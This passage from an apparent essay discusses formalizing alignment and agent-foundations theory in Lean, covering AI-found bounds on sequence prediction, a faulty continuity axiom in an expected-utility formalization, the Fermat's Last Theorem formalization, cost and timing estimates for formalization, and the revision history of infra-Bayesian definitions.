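For any exponent *a* below 1/4 and every large enough length *n*, some sequence *x* of 0s and 1s has ARC(*x*) ≥ *n*ᵃ × ZLC(*x*). For a sequence of a million letters, the guaranteed factor drops from about 254 to about 63. Her predictor is therefore better on interleaved sequences than she had shown, but improving this inequality further cannot give the guarantee she wanted. A different kind of fast predictor may still exist.

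*Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) avoids the obstacle by restricting the programs. In a layered program, all the zips at a given depth combine the same number of words, and this number comes from a fixed set. The measure of complexity is then the largest number of zips at any one depth. The table shows the benefit of each restriction, ignoring constant factors.

| Description of the sequence | Mistakes of the best known fast predictor | Memory it needs |
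|---|---|---|
| Joining pieces end to end, with a program of size *m* | *m* log *n* | *m* log *n* |
| Copying between evenly spaced positions, with *m* lines | *m* log *n* | No useful bound known |
| Interleaving, with a program of size *m* | At most *m* *n*^(1/4) log *n*, through the copying language | No useful bound known |
| Layered interleaving, with at most *m* zips at each depth | *m* times powers of log *m* and log *n* | *m* times powers of log *m* and log *n* |

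### Why the exponent is one quarter

A small case shows why copying struggles with interleaved words. Zipping two copies of abb gives aabbbb, and zipping that with a third copy gives aaabbbb. The letters of the three copies end up in these positions:

| Copy of abb | First letter | Second letter | Third letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 0 | 4 | Beyond the end |
| Copy 2 | 2 | 6 | Beyond the end |
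| Copy 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The first letter appears earliest in copy 1, but the second appears earliest in copy 3, because the letters are four places apart in copy 1 and two apart in copy 3. A description may copy only from earlier positions, so copy 3 can take its first letter from copy 1, but copy 1 has to take its second letter from copy 3. No single copy can therefore serve as the original for the others. In a layered program, all copies of a word have the same spacing, so the copies come in the same order for every letter.

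The order can change only near the start of a word. Suppose one copy puts letter *t* at position *st* + *i*, and another, with a smaller spacing *s*\*, puts it at *s*\**t* + *i*\*, where *i*\* is less than *s*\*. If the copy with the larger spacing comes first at letter *t*, then

*st* + *i* < *s*\**t* + *i*\*, so (*s* − *s*\*)*t* < *s*\*

Multiplying by *t* gives (*s* − *s*\*)*t*² ≤ *s*\**t* ≤ *st* + *i* < *n*. Since *s* − *s*\* is at least 1, *t* is less than √*n*.

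For the upper bound, Mayer describes the early letters of each copy one at a time, up to a threshold *μ*, and copies whole stretches at once beyond it. The early letters take about *μ* lines for each reference in the zipline program. Few of the problematic stretches reach past the threshold, and they add about √*n*/*μ* lines per reference. The total, *μ* + √*n*/*μ*, is smallest when *μ* is *n*^(1/4). For a million letters, a threshold of 32 gives about 63 lines per reference, while thresholds of 10 and 100 both give 110. Copying every stretch as a block, however short, gives only a cube-root bound.

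The lower bound requires words that are hard to copy. The construction makes *H* copies of each of certain words, has the copies take turns being earliest, and fills the stretches where each is earliest with new random bits. To copy many new bits, a line would have to match them by luck. The probability of matching *u* independent bits is about 2⁻ᵘ, and there are at most *n*⁴ lines to consider, so if *u* is at least 5 log₂ *n*, the chance that any line succeeds is about 1/*n*. Each line therefore copies only about (log *n*)² new bits, and ARC exceeds ZLC by a factor of about *H*/(log *n*)². For each copy to stay earliest long enough, the spacings have to be about *H*³. The copied words have about *H* letters, so the whole word has about *H*⁴ letters, and *H* is about *n*^(1/4).

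### How the AI systems found it

Mayer ran AI agents from Anthropic (several Claude 5.5 models in Claude Code) and OpenAI (Codex with GPT-6 Astra). The agents worked in rounds that Mayer started, stopped and redirected. Codex first showed that a gap of at least *n*^(1/6) exists between the two measures, and found the first upper bound of order *n*^(1/4), with an extra logarithmic factor. Claude Opus found the first lower bound with an exponent close to 1/4. In later rounds, aimed at simpler proofs and better constants, Opus produced the final proof of the upper bound and the final form of the hard words, building on earlier work by both systems. Codex found the extension to every large enough length while auditing the paper.

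The working rules required a model from the other company to review each result without seeing earlier reviews, and required a further audit of one result in ten, chosen at random. Codex also made four full audits of the paper. It found errors in three of them, all since corrected, and in the fourth a minor problem that a change in the Lean version then made irrelevant. Mayer does not describe the errors. They don't cast doubt on the kernel, which checks the Lean proofs and not the paper. The paper can state a lemma slightly wrongly or leave out a condition even when the Lean proof is correct.

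Mayer chose the research direction, asked for a better exponent and simpler proofs, and selected which proofs to publish. Mayer read and edited the whole main text but read the appendices, which contain most of the detailed proofs, only at the level of their arguments. Mayer checked some parts of them more closely, and in doing so found a missing converse in the treatment of programs whose copies all have equal spacing. Mayer also compared the main Lean definitions and the Lean statements of the three main results with the text.

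This division of labour is close to the one the Manifund applicant proposes, except that Claude agents also wrote the definitions and statements. Codex checked that these matched the text, and a person reviewed the most important ones.

The theorems also offer some protection against a faulty definition. If the agents had forgotten that a description may copy only from earlier positions, a single line could copy every letter from itself. Every word would then have an ARC of 1, and the lower bound would be false. A definition that was too strict could have made the upper bound false. Nearly matching upper and lower bounds are therefore better evidence of a faithful encoding than either bound alone.

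The Lean version covers every numbered definition, statement and proof step in the paper's own argument, except some comparisons with other measures that depend on published results. It uses only Lean's standard axioms. The agents formalized few of the results the paper cites, but they did formalize Kosoy's theorem that ARC is no larger than ZLC when all copies of each word have equal spacing. The Lean theorem takes the other cited comparisons it needs as hypotheses.

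Her predictor is among the results they left out, so the connection to prediction still rests on a proof that has not been machine-checked, although the kernel has confirmed how the two measures compare. Formalizing that connection would require a definition of polynomial time, which was also the main difficulty in encoding logical induction. The inequality between ARC and ZLC doesn't need that definition, because it involves only counts of lines and references.

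### What an advance encoding would have saved

The student who proposed a question bank expected theorists to need formal definitions before they could put questions to a strong prover. In this case the question was an open problem in a paper, which Kosoy stated in one sentence after about a page of definitions in ordinary mathematical language.

Mayer doesn't say whether the agents wrote the Lean definitions before or after they found the answer. If they wrote them afterwards, formalization played no part in the discovery. If they wrote them first, they did so during the project from the published text, so an existing Lean library would have saved only that step. Either way, nobody needed to encode the theory before a capable prover existed.

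This was a favourable case, though, because words, positions and programs are finite objects and the definitions leave little room for interpretation. Mayer, who works at Kosoy's laboratory, describes evenly spaced positions by a start, a step and a length, while Kosoy uses a step, a remainder and two endpoints, but both notations describe exactly the same sets of positions. Infra-Bayesian regret, which has two rival formulas, was a much less favourable case.

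The case is better evidence for encoding theory alongside new results. The appendices contain a long construction built on prime numbers and random choices, which one person would struggle to check line by line. The Lean proof let Mayer concentrate on the definitions and main statements. It also produced formal definitions of ARC and ZLC that others can use. The paper lists five open problems, most of which somebody could now state in Lean with little more work. Answering one question has therefore also produced a small question bank like the one the student wanted. One of the problems is whether ARC is at most some fixed power of ZLC, up to a constant. If it is, the existing predictor would make few mistakes on every sequence with a short enough zipline program.

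Kosoy worked differently on her third paper. She wrote notes with the algorithms and proof outlines, and AI systems turned them into most of the text outside the introduction. The AI systems also corrected some minor technical errors in the notes and filled in missing details, such as how to run the predictor with limited numerical precision. She reviewed everything they wrote. Her account of the process doesn't mention a proof assistant.

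Her review only partly answers the student's worry about hidden gaps, because one expert reading a paper can miss some. It also shows that a theorist can get substantial help from AI without formalizing anything. Formalizing the third paper now would be a useful experiment because it would show how many errors her review missed and how many of them mattered.

### An expected-utility theorem for indifferent agents

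The definitions of ARC and ZLC were new in 2026. A classical subject might seem safer to encode because its definitions have been in textbooks for decades. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalizes the 1944 von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and presents the result as a foundation for AI alignment, among other applications.

The theorem concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, each of which gives exact probabilities to a finite set of outcomes. If the agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, then there is a utility function, a number for each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Completeness, the axiom that the agent can compare any two lotteries, takes one short line of Lean:

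```lean
complete : ∀ p q : Lottery X, pref p q ∨ pref q p
```

Here `pref p q` means that the agent considers *p* at least as good as *q*. Transitivity is equally easy to state. Under the independence axiom, an agent that strictly prefers *p* to *q* also prefers a mixture of *p* and a third lottery to a mixture of *q* and that lottery in the same proportions.

The problem is in the continuity axiom. The usual version says that if *p* is strictly better than *q* and *q* is strictly better than *r*, then some mixture of *p* and *r* must be better than *q* and another must be worse. Li's version, in both the prose and the printed Lean, assumes only that *p* is at least as good as *q*, *q* is at least as good as *r*, and *p* is strictly better than *r*. It therefore also applies when *p* and *q* are the same lottery.

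Let *p* and *q* both be $10 for certain, let *r* be nothing, and suppose that the agent prefers $10 to nothing. The axioms then contradict each other:

1. By continuity, there is a probability α strictly between 0 and 1 such that an α chance of $10 is strictly better than $10 for certain.
2. By independence, mixing both sides of the agent's preference with $10 preserves it. So $10 for certain is strictly better than an α chance of $10, whatever α is.

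An agent that prefers $10 to nothing, such as one that maximizes expected money, therefore can't satisfy the axioms. The same argument works for any two lotteries, so the only agents that satisfy all the printed axioms are those indifferent between all lotteries.

The theorem is valid, and Lean's kernel correctly accepts a proof of it. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes does have a utility function, which gives every outcome the same number. But the theorem applies to none of the agents it was meant to describe. Requiring both preferences in the continuity axiom to be strict fixes this.

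Li expects formalization to make the theorem's boundary conditions clearer, but it can do so only if somebody tests them. This mistake appears exactly at a boundary, where *p* equals *q*. A good sanity-check lemma would state that an agent who ranks lotteries by expected money satisfies all the axioms. Anyone trying to prove it would soon have found the mistake. Trying to prove the main theorem would not have revealed it, because the faulty axioms make that proof easier.

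This shows a risk in the plan to leave encoding to AI systems and check only the proofs. The continuity axiom is decades old, and its standard form fits in a sentence. If a paper with a machine-checked proof can still get it wrong, a new definition of regret or agency is at greater risk. A better prover would not have prevented the error, because the proof was valid.

Even with the repair, the theorem has limited use in alignment theory. An agent that wants to help people and one that wants to harm them can both satisfy the axioms, so anything specific to alignment has to come from further definitions. Infra-Bayesian agents also don't fit the framework, because it requires every lottery to have exact probabilities, and a bet on an urn with an unknown mixture doesn't have them.

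An infra-Bayesian library would need a different structure for preferences, not just an extension of these axioms to such bets, because infra-Bayesian preferences can violate independence. In the earlier urn example, betting on red or on black guarantees an average of $40, and choosing the colour with a fair coin raises the guaranteed average to $50. The agent is indifferent between the two colours, so independence, which also covers indifference, implies that a half-and-half mixture of red and black is worth the same as black alone. But the agent values the mixture at $50 and black alone at $40.

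### Learning theory and the gaps that remain

Most of the other machine-checked material is ordinary learning theory. For example, Zhang formalized proofs that two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms converge. Besides its results on gradient descent and scoring rules, gasstationmanager's library contains the universal approximation theorem (roughly, that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function). It also has a result on implicit regularization, the tendency of gradient descent to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

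These theorems could support a formal learning-theoretic agenda, but they start from settled definitions. They are also general machine learning mathematics, which people outside alignment have their own reasons to formalize, so alignment theorists who wait may not have to do this part themselves. Geoffrey Irving's 2023 project, which formalized a theoretical result in AI safety, is closer to the field's own questions.

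gasstationmanager is not a learning theorist and writes that the library already goes beyond what its developer knows of the subject. Codex and Claude Code made the work possible. That creates an obvious problem: the person in charge may be unable to tell whether a theorem states what a learning theorist would expect. The library keeps bare theorem statements in a separate directory and uses two tools, SafeVerify and comparator, to confirm that each proof establishes its statement. A related project, VibeRegistry, applies the same checks to other people's repositories and lets human experts sign off on the statements.

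The expert's approval is essential because both tools would presumably pass the expected-utility theorem, whose proof does establish what it states. An economist who read the axioms carefully, or tried them on an agent that likes money, could have withheld approval.

VibeRegistry does not impose common definitions on the projects it lists. gasstationmanager admits that this could get messy but thinks AI systems may be able to sort it out. They probably can when the definitions are equivalent, as with the two notations for evenly spaced positions. No translation exists when the definitions differ in substance, as the competing formulas for regret do, so someone has to decide which formula the theory needs. A decentralized registry would at least allow rival definitions to coexist until theorists choose, which may suit agent foundations better than the early consensus the student hoped for.

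None of these projects covers credal sets, infra-Bayesian regret or the logical induction criterion, and the Manifund applicant still lists logical induction among the work to encode. The closest existing work is the formal provability theory behind FairBot, which could help with statements about arithmetic, and Mathlib's tools for convex sets and probability.

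## What formalization costs, and how fast the cost is falling

No formal library of credal sets or logical induction exists, so estimates of what one would cost have to draw on other subjects. The available figures come from one very large proof in number theory, hundreds of new results that AI systems found, and a few dozen papers in economics and information theory.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

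Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project in 2024 to formalize the theorem in Lean, and mathematicians expected it to take years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had formalized the theorem in 11 days.

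Dozens of Claude agents worked in parallel from 7 August. They wrote about 13 million lines of Lean, including about 2.5 million lines of generated boilerplate, and proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses about 29,500. This took about six billion output tokens, the word fragments a language model writes. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one line of Lean that states the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities.

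Earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, a Columbia University group, reports that the agents also duplicated each other's work. About 7 per cent of the final proof, not counting boilerplate, comes from these attempts.

The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that members of DAPLab had built with collaborators. It keeps all statements in a shared graph that shows which theorems depend on which. An agent can prove a theorem from unproved statements, and the theorem counts as finished once other agents have proved those statements. This is the same idea as Lean's `sorry`, applied to tens of thousands of statements. Each statement also has a plain-language description, so agents can search for results they need instead of proving them again.

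The agents spent part of their effort checking that statements were true as written, usually before other agents worked on them. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing that a particular case was fine. Another agent worked out that case and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to use the lemma.

The agents greatly overestimated how long their work would take. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major part of the proof, but they finished it that evening. They had estimated "weeks" for another step, which took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. Forecasts of how long such work will take are likely to be off by similar amounts.

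### What Buzzard still has to do

Buzzard compiled the proof himself, and it passed when he ran comparator on it. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he explains what remains of his own project, which a British research council funded with £1 million over five years. He had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, so Claude's proof goes further than his would have. But he had also promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write an interactive document for exploring the modern proof. Claude followed an exposition from 1995 instead, and Buzzard doubts that Anthropic will write such a document.

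He adds that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from the result, since he was already 99.9 per cent sure of the proof. He is interested in AI's new ability to formalize thousands of pages of difficult literature.

Buzzard's remaining work is largely choosing definitions that other people will build on and explaining the mathematics to them. Claude's code doesn't replace that work. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept, and Buzzard found that, on a machine with 96 cores, the code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib.

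### Why the Fermat result transfers only partly

The Claude agents had a published proof to follow. Mathlib already contained the theorem's statement and much of the basic mathematics, and the agents adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier one. That earlier project also covers the smallest exponents, which Claude's main argument doesn't reach. Alignment theory has much less existing work to build on, and for some of its central questions there is no proof to follow.

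The Fermat project also had the advantage that its theorem mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. To prove it, the agents had to define modular curves, Galois representations and many other objects. But even if one of those definitions was wrong, as long as Lean accepted the proof, the theorem would still be true and its meaning would be unchanged.

Theorem statements in infra-Bayesian learning theory contain the difficult definitions. A mistake in the definition of regret changes what a learnability theorem means, and the proof can't correct it. The Fermat run is therefore strong evidence that proving has become cheap, but weak evidence about the cost of formalizing definitions.

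Proofs in alignment theory will usually be much smaller, too. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The proposition about priors and learnability discussed earlier needs far less mathematics.

### The price of a new proof

AI systems can also find new proofs cheaply. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results from August 2026, each of which solves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. Finding all ten took roughly $2,000 worth of tokens, according to the company, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That figure excludes the cost of formalizing each argument in Lean, which the model did afterward.

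In October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, many with Lean proofs. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems.

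Formalization lagged behind discovery. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Lean would normally catch such an error, so these corrections illustrate the value of formalization when there are hundreds of proofs to check.

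The 4,000 problems may be the most relevant number for alignment theorists. Somebody had to supply them, and agent foundations has no list of that length. This supports the student's claim that posing questions would become the bottleneck. It doesn't show that the questions have to be in Lean, since more than half of the main results had no Lean version and the model evidently didn't need formal statements to start from.

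### Formalizing economics papers

Theoretical economics is a closer comparison because its theorems concern agents, preferences and strategies, and a small change in a definition can make a theorem false. *ECONCSLIB* (Garg, 2026) describes a Lean library and a workflow for formalizing research papers with AI. By July 2026, the library covered 20 papers completely, 14 of them Garg's own, and four more in part. Garg had written none of its nearly one million lines of Lean.

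The user gives a paper to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The agent lists the paper's definitions and theorems, draws a graph of how they depend on each other, and formalizes them. It puts the paper's own definitions and statements in one short file without proofs, so a reader has much less to check. One language model then translates this file back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and another compares the translation with the original. A dashboard shows the two versions side by side so a person can compare them too.

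By early June, Garg had finished 13 papers and had about five more in progress. The tokens would have cost about $16,400 at OpenAI's listed prices, or roughly $900 to $1,300 a paper, depending on how one counts the unfinished ones. On OpenAI's most expensive subscription, at $200 a month, a paper uses about a week's quota, or around $50. OpenAI is therefore subsidizing most of the cost, and the price to users could rise even as the models improve.

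Anthropic gives no cost for the Fermat run, but Garg's prices also allow a rough guess. At $30 per million output tokens, the run's six billion tokens would cost $180,000. Output, however, was only an eighth of Garg's bill, because rereading text the agents had already processed cost far more. If the proportions were the same, the Fermat run would have cost about $1.4 million. The true figure could be very different, since Anthropic used its own internal model. Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million grant.

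The economics papers took human effort as well. Between late April and early June, Garg sent the agents more than 2,000 messages. Garg often just told them to keep going, but also asked whether a theorem in Lean matched the one in the paper, or whether the agent had assumed a step it was supposed to prove. Garg had the agents record such corrections as instructions for later papers, and they gradually needed less supervision.

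The cost of about $1,000 covers checked proofs but not human review of the statements being proved. As of July, people had reviewed only 10 of the 704 definitions and statements in the 20 finished papers, all 10 in the same paper. Garg calls this review the key bottleneck. Garg admits being unable to tell, for example, whether the library's definition of Thompson sampling, a method for choosing actions under uncertainty, is right. The models that compare translations could miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code.

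The length of a formalization also varies greatly between papers. Gale and Shapley's classic paper on stable matching took only 388 lines, because the shared library already contained nearly everything it needed. A paper on surge pricing for drivers took about 143,000 lines, much of it for continuous probability. Formalizing the first few papers in a subject takes extra work that later papers can reuse, and an infra-Bayesian library would be starting at that early stage.

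Two of the four unfinished papers need results about computational complexity, and Garg is waiting for other libraries such as CSLib to provide them. Logical induction needs the same kind of theory, so waiting could save its formalizers some of their hardest work.

### A smaller library with reviewed definitions

*EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate library with the same name. People who know both Lean and economics choose its definitions and check its statements, while AI helps with the proofs. It has about 40,000 lines, 4% of Garg's total.

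It also contains open problems, as the student's question bank does. One is whether people can always divide a set of indivisible goods so that nobody would envy anyone else's share if any single item were removed from it. The answer is known to be yes for up to three people. Bei and colleagues also plan to adopt a second placeholder, `answer(sorry)`, for questions whose answer is unknown. The solver has to fill in a number, a function, or "true" or "false", and then prove it correct. This would suit much of alignment theory, where a theorist often doesn't know whether a conjecture is true.

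Bei and colleagues found AI very good at writing short proofs, producing first drafts of statements and repairing proofs after a definition changed. It was much less reliable at choosing definitions that captured the intended idea and could be reused in later work. To make reuse easier, they put as little as possible into each definition. Their definition of a strategic game contains only the players' strategies and payoffs, and they require finitely many of either only in theorems that need it.

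The earlier `CredalSet` sketch does the opposite. Its definition assumes a finite set of histories, so anyone who later wanted infinite histories would have to rewrite it. An AI prover working on a finite problem would have no reason to flag this.

The library already includes a proof of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the construction of a logical inductor requires, so a formalizer who starts now won't have to prove it.

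### Reuse and upkeep

AI-written proofs are often hard to reuse in other projects. Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification*, list eight recent AI-assisted results in information theory, six of which have Lean proofs, and complain that these proofs are "not easily reusable". One of the proofs is too long for a person to read line by line. When researchers want to verify another result, the AI system typically starts from scratch and writes another very long proof.

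Yan and colleagues responded by building a library for rate-distortion theory, which studies how far data can be compressed for a given average error. They checked the definitions and statements against the intended mathematics before letting AI complete the proofs. Even textbook definitions required choices. For example, a standard textbook defines an achievable level of error using a limit that might not exist, so the library uses the upper limit, which always exists.

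Buzzard was more optimistic after the Fermat proof, concluding that AI-written formal mathematics is now "robust enough to be built upon". The two findings are compatible because the Fermat agents worked from one shared graph, so later theorems could use earlier ones directly, whereas the information theory proofs came from separate projects. Reuse seems to depend mainly on shared definitions, so it makes sense to encode definitions early, but theorists have little reason to accumulate proofs for later use.

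Stockpiled proofs also need upkeep, because Lean and Mathlib keep changing. When Mathlib's contributors change a definition, they repair the parts of Mathlib that use it, but other projects have to make their own repairs or stay on an old version. Staying on an old version causes no problems until somebody wants to combine the project with newer work. Recompiling millions of lines after every update takes a lot of computation, but a few thousand lines of definitions and statements are easy to maintain.

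Changing the theory itself can do more damage. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *LeanMarathon* that changing one definition can break distant proofs, and that a wrong statement can make all the later work irrelevant. Their system of AI agents therefore begins by drafting every statement with a placeholder for its proof, and tries to arrange the statements so that correcting one affects as few others as possible. A reviewing agent, which can't edit the file, then compares the target theorems with the statements people supplied. Other agents start proving only after it approves them. In three runs, the system formalized seven theorems from two research papers and proved 258 lemmas and theorems along the way. A commercial system with a single agent failed on both papers after tens of hours.

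AI can do much of this repair work. But a repaired file can compile even if some of its statements now mean something slightly different, so someone has to review every statement that changed.

| Job | Main cost now | Effect of better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing definitions | Theorists' time, including several rounds of revision | Provers expose bad definitions sooner, but people still have to decide what they mean. |
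| Encoding | Tokens and supervision, with more of both when no shared library exists | The cost falls quickly for settled definitions. |
| Proving | Tokens | The cost falls fastest, because Lean can check the result. |
| Review | Time of the few people who know both the theory and Lean | AI can point out suspicious statements, but the final judgement gets cheaper only slowly. |
| Upkeep | Computing time, repairs and repeated review | Repairs get cheaper, but reviewing changed statements doesn't get much cheaper. |

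### When to start

A simple calculation shows how these costs affect timing. Its inputs are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy:

- encoding a body of theory costs $60,000 today;
- the price halves every six months;
- the alternative to starting now is to start in a year.

The price falls from $60,000 to $15,000 after a year, so waiting saves $45,000. Starting now is worthwhile only if having the statements a year sooner is worth more than that, an average of $3,750 a month.

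If a researcher costs $10,000 a month, the week or two that the student expected a question bank to save is worth at most about $5,000. The bank would therefore have to help at least nine researchers to justify starting now.

Starting partway through the year can be better than starting now or waiting the full year. The first month of waiting saves about $6,500, but the twelfth saves only about $1,800. If the statements are worth $3,750 a month, starting now and starting in a year are equally good, but starting in five months is about $7,500 better than either. Starting now is best only if the statements are worth more than $6,500 a month.

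Now suppose that choosing and reviewing the definitions costs another $20,000, and that this price never falls. By itself this changes nothing, because the theorist pays the same amount whenever she starts. It matters if she might replace the definition during the year. Let *p* be the probability of that. If it happens, she has to pay $15,000 for a new encoding and $20,000 for new judgement, and the old statements will have been useful for perhaps six months. On average, starting now then costs

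$45,000 + $35,000 × *p*

more than waiting, and provides 12 − 6*p* extra months of use. Dividing the cost by the months gives the value per month at which starting now breaks even with waiting a year.

| Assumptions | Extra cost of starting now | Extra months of use | Break-even value per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $45,000 | 12 | $3,750 |
| Price halves every three months | $56,250 | 12 | $4,690 |
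| Price halves every twelve months | $30,000 | 12 | $2,500 |
| Basic case plus $20,000 of judgement | $45,000 | 12 | $3,750 |
| The same, with a 30% chance of replacement | $55,500 | 10.2 | $5,440 |
| The same, with a 50% chance of replacement | $62,500 | 9 | $6,940 |
| Encoding costs $1,300, with no judgement or replacement | $975 | 12 | $80 |
| Encoding costs $1,300, with $20,000 of judgement and a 30% chance of replacement | $7,070 | 10.2 | $690 |

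The last two rows use the upper end of Garg's cost per paper. At that price, cheaper encoding is hardly a reason to wait. It accounts for less than $1,000 of the $7,070 in the final row, and nearly all the rest comes from the risk of having to repeat the human judgement. Alignment theory will probably cost more to encode than an economics paper at first, because it has no shared library, but the price would have to be many times higher to matter as much as that risk.

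How fast the cost is falling is the least certain input. None of these projects formalized the same material at two dates, so we can't measure a trend from them. Comparing Buzzard's five-year grant with Claude's 11 days doesn't give us one either, because Buzzard is formalizing a different proof and has promised more than a proof.

Replacing a definition isn't always a loss. In Kosoy's loop, encoding a definition may be how a theorist discovers that it is bad. If the discovery saves her $20,000 of work on theorems she would have had to discard, the break-even value with a 30 per cent chance of replacement drops from $5,440 to about $4,850 a month.

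The calculation also applies to each definition separately, so a theorist could encode FairBot now and leave infra-Bayesian updating for later.

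## How often the theory's definitions have changed

People often worry that formalizing a young theory would lock in its first definitions. The history of infra-Bayesianism can be used to test this worry, because Kosoy and her collaborators have revised the theory in ordinary prose for years. They needed several attempts to define infra-Bayesian updating, so it is a good candidate to formalize later.

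### From credal sets and back again

Kosoy's early posts on the subject dealt with "incomplete models". A hypothesis was a credal set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. It could express a partial pattern, such as "every other bit is 0", without describing the rest of the sequence. The learner made predictions but took no actions.

Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, planned to summarize these posts in one short article. But as he explains in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the ideas "didn't really work" once he and Kosoy got into the details. They wanted an agent to stick to the plan it would have chosen in advance even after seeing new evidence, but they found no good way to update a set of environments that achieved this. Sets of environments were also redundant. Suppose one environment always produces outcome 0 and another always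 produces outcome 1. Adding a third, in which the outcome equals the agent's action, makes no difference, because one of the first two already gives the same result whatever the agent does.

Five months later they published a replacement. Each member of the set now had a scale and an offset, as in the earlier example of the green and red light. Members could also contain negative probabilities, which dropped out of the final results. A hypothesis became a "belief function", which assigns a set of these objects to each policy. Later posts call belief functions "laws".

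The new theory also used a device called the Nirvana trick for problems in which a predictor knows the agent's policy. Each environment contains a fixed prediction of what the agent will do. If the agent does something else, it receives an enormous reward, called Nirvana. An agent that plans for the worst case can ignore environments where the prediction is wrong, so it effectively assumes that the prediction is right. In one version the reward was infinite, which covered every problem of this type but made the mathematics ugly. In the other, the agent received the maximum ordinary reward forever, which was neater but covered fewer problems.

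Kosoy and Appel used simpler objects in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. A contribution is like a probability distribution, except that its probabilities may add up to less than 1. An ultracontribution is a nonempty, closed and convex set of contributions that contains every contribution smaller than one of its members. The agent now minimizes its worst expected loss instead of maximizing its worst expected reward.

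The old and new objects are closely related. Suppose a contribution θ has total probability λ, and losses ℓ lie between 0 and 1, so that the reward is 1 − ℓ. If the missing probability counts as no loss, the expected reward is:

1 − θ(ℓ) = θ(1 − ℓ) + (1 − λ)

A contribution is therefore an object with scale λ whose offset has to be 1 − λ. This restriction makes the Nirvana trick almost automatic, because a hypothesis can omit the probability of histories in which the prediction fails. The restriction also makes the objects less general. In the example of the light, the second environment fits this form because it had scale 0.2 and offset 0.8, but the first doesn't, because it had scale 0.8 and offset 0.

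Kosoy and Appel call the switch from rewards to losses purely notational, and Appel found it fairly easy to convert the proofs he had already written.

Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which the theory's creators now recommend to beginners, returns to credal sets for most of its length. It introduces contributions only in its fifth part, together with "supracontributions", which play the same role as ultracontributions. Kosoy's recent papers on learning also use credal sets. One of the theory's creators has since doubted that a neat update rule was necessary, and considers good learning algorithms more important.

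Adding all smaller contributions to a credal set turns it into an ultracontribution, and its worst expected loss stays the same because losses are never negative. Credal sets have therefore survived every revision. The main results have lasted too. After the 2020 posts, one creator expected the formalism to become much more elegant but thought that consistent updating, the definition of learning and most of the treatment of updateless choice would remain. Gelb's series still includes learnability and a theorem about pseudocausality.

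### A requirement that nobody wanted

Physicalism had a more serious revision. Most theories of agents draw a sharp line between the agent and its environment, and describe the world through the agent's observations. Such an agent may take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics will change if every pixel of its camera turns the same colour, because that event is simple to describe in pixels. A physicalist agent treats itself as part of the world, and its losses depend on which computations the world is running.

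Kosoy and Appel defined a function, the bridge transform, to work out which computations these are. It takes a joint belief about physics and the results of computations and returns a belief about which computations are running. Suppose a single program outputs either 1 or 2. Each possibility in the returned belief contains the program's true output and the set of outputs compatible with the physical facts. If the set is {1}, the physical facts determine the output, so the program is running. If it is {1, 2}, nothing in the world depends on the output, so the program isn't running.

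The original transform obeyed a rule called monotonicity. For example, whenever it allowed the pair (1, {1, 2}), it also had to allow (1, {1}). Every belief therefore included the possibility that all programs were running, so no agent could be sure that a particular program wasn't. The rule also meant that, in the theory, a selfish agent with several copies could care only about the copy that was best off.

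In 2025, Marcus Ogren published new definitions without this rule in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, using mathematics he credits to Kosoy. The new transform starts from the output of the old one, keeps only the possibilities in which as little as possible is running, and then adds whatever the definition of a hypothesis requires. The old transform is therefore still part of the theory, and the new proofs use a proposition from the original post several times.

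But the new transform lacks at least one useful property of the old one. Under the old transform, ruling out possibilities in an agent's initial belief never added new ones to the result. If an agent knows nothing about the program's output, the new transform returns only possibilities with the set {1, 2}, so the agent concludes that the program isn't running. If the agent instead knows that the output is 1, the new transform returns (1, {1}), which wasn't in the first result, and the agent concludes that the program is running. In a Lean library, any proof that relied on the old property would stop compiling.

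Ogren writes that the change makes "a significant fraction" of the original post obsolete. Further changes are likely, since nobody has yet defined a physicalist version of regret that would allow learning. Ogren also suggests looking for a list of properties that only one transform satisfies, which could lead to another definition. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which builds on the framework, describes it as "still somewhat tentative".

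### A logic without a setting

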